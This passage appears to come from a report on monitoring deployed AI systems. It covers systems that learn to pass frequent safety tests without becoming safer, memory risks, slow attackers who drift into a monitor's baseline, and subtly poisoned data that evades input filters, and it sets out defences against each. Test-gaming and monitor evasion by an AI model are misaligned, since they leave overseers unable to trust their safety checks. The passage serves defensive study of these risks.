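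A system that is tested frequently could also learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer. The operator can avoid this by testing a saved copy and then deleting it, but outside auditors who can reach only the live service cannot.

Memory is easier to control than learned weights because the operator can delete a harmful entry. Still, a chatbot that stores a customer's preferences or retrieves old conversations can behave differently while its weights stay the same. Abbas and colleagues recommend rules for what a system may store, who can retrieve it and when it expires, along with tests of whether deletion works and whether attackers can extract private information. Safety tests should also be run with stored memories as well as an empty memory, since a long-term customer's chatbot may respond differently from a new customer's.

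### Attackers who change slowly

Gradual change can also hide an attack. If a monitor keeps replacing its reference data with recent inputs, an attacker who changes their behaviour slowly enough can make it part of the baseline. Keeping the reference data from the last safety assessment makes the total change since then visible, and a sequential test can add up evidence that is too weak to raise an alarm in any single week.

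Small changes can still escape detection. In one of Sadeghian and colleagues' experiments, an input filter caught 99.9% of obviously corrupted data but only 0.5% of data subtly corrupted to evade it. RAR's rollbacks did not make up for the missed data, and RAR did worse than policies that simply kept retraining.

An operator can make slow attacks harder by limiting how much any one user can add to the training data or shared memory. The operator can also have experts grade a random sample of answers, including answers to requests that raised no alarm, which helps because an attacker cannot predict which answers the experts will check. But random samples rarely include an uncommon attack, so the operator also needs to repeat adversarial tests even when the monitors show no change.
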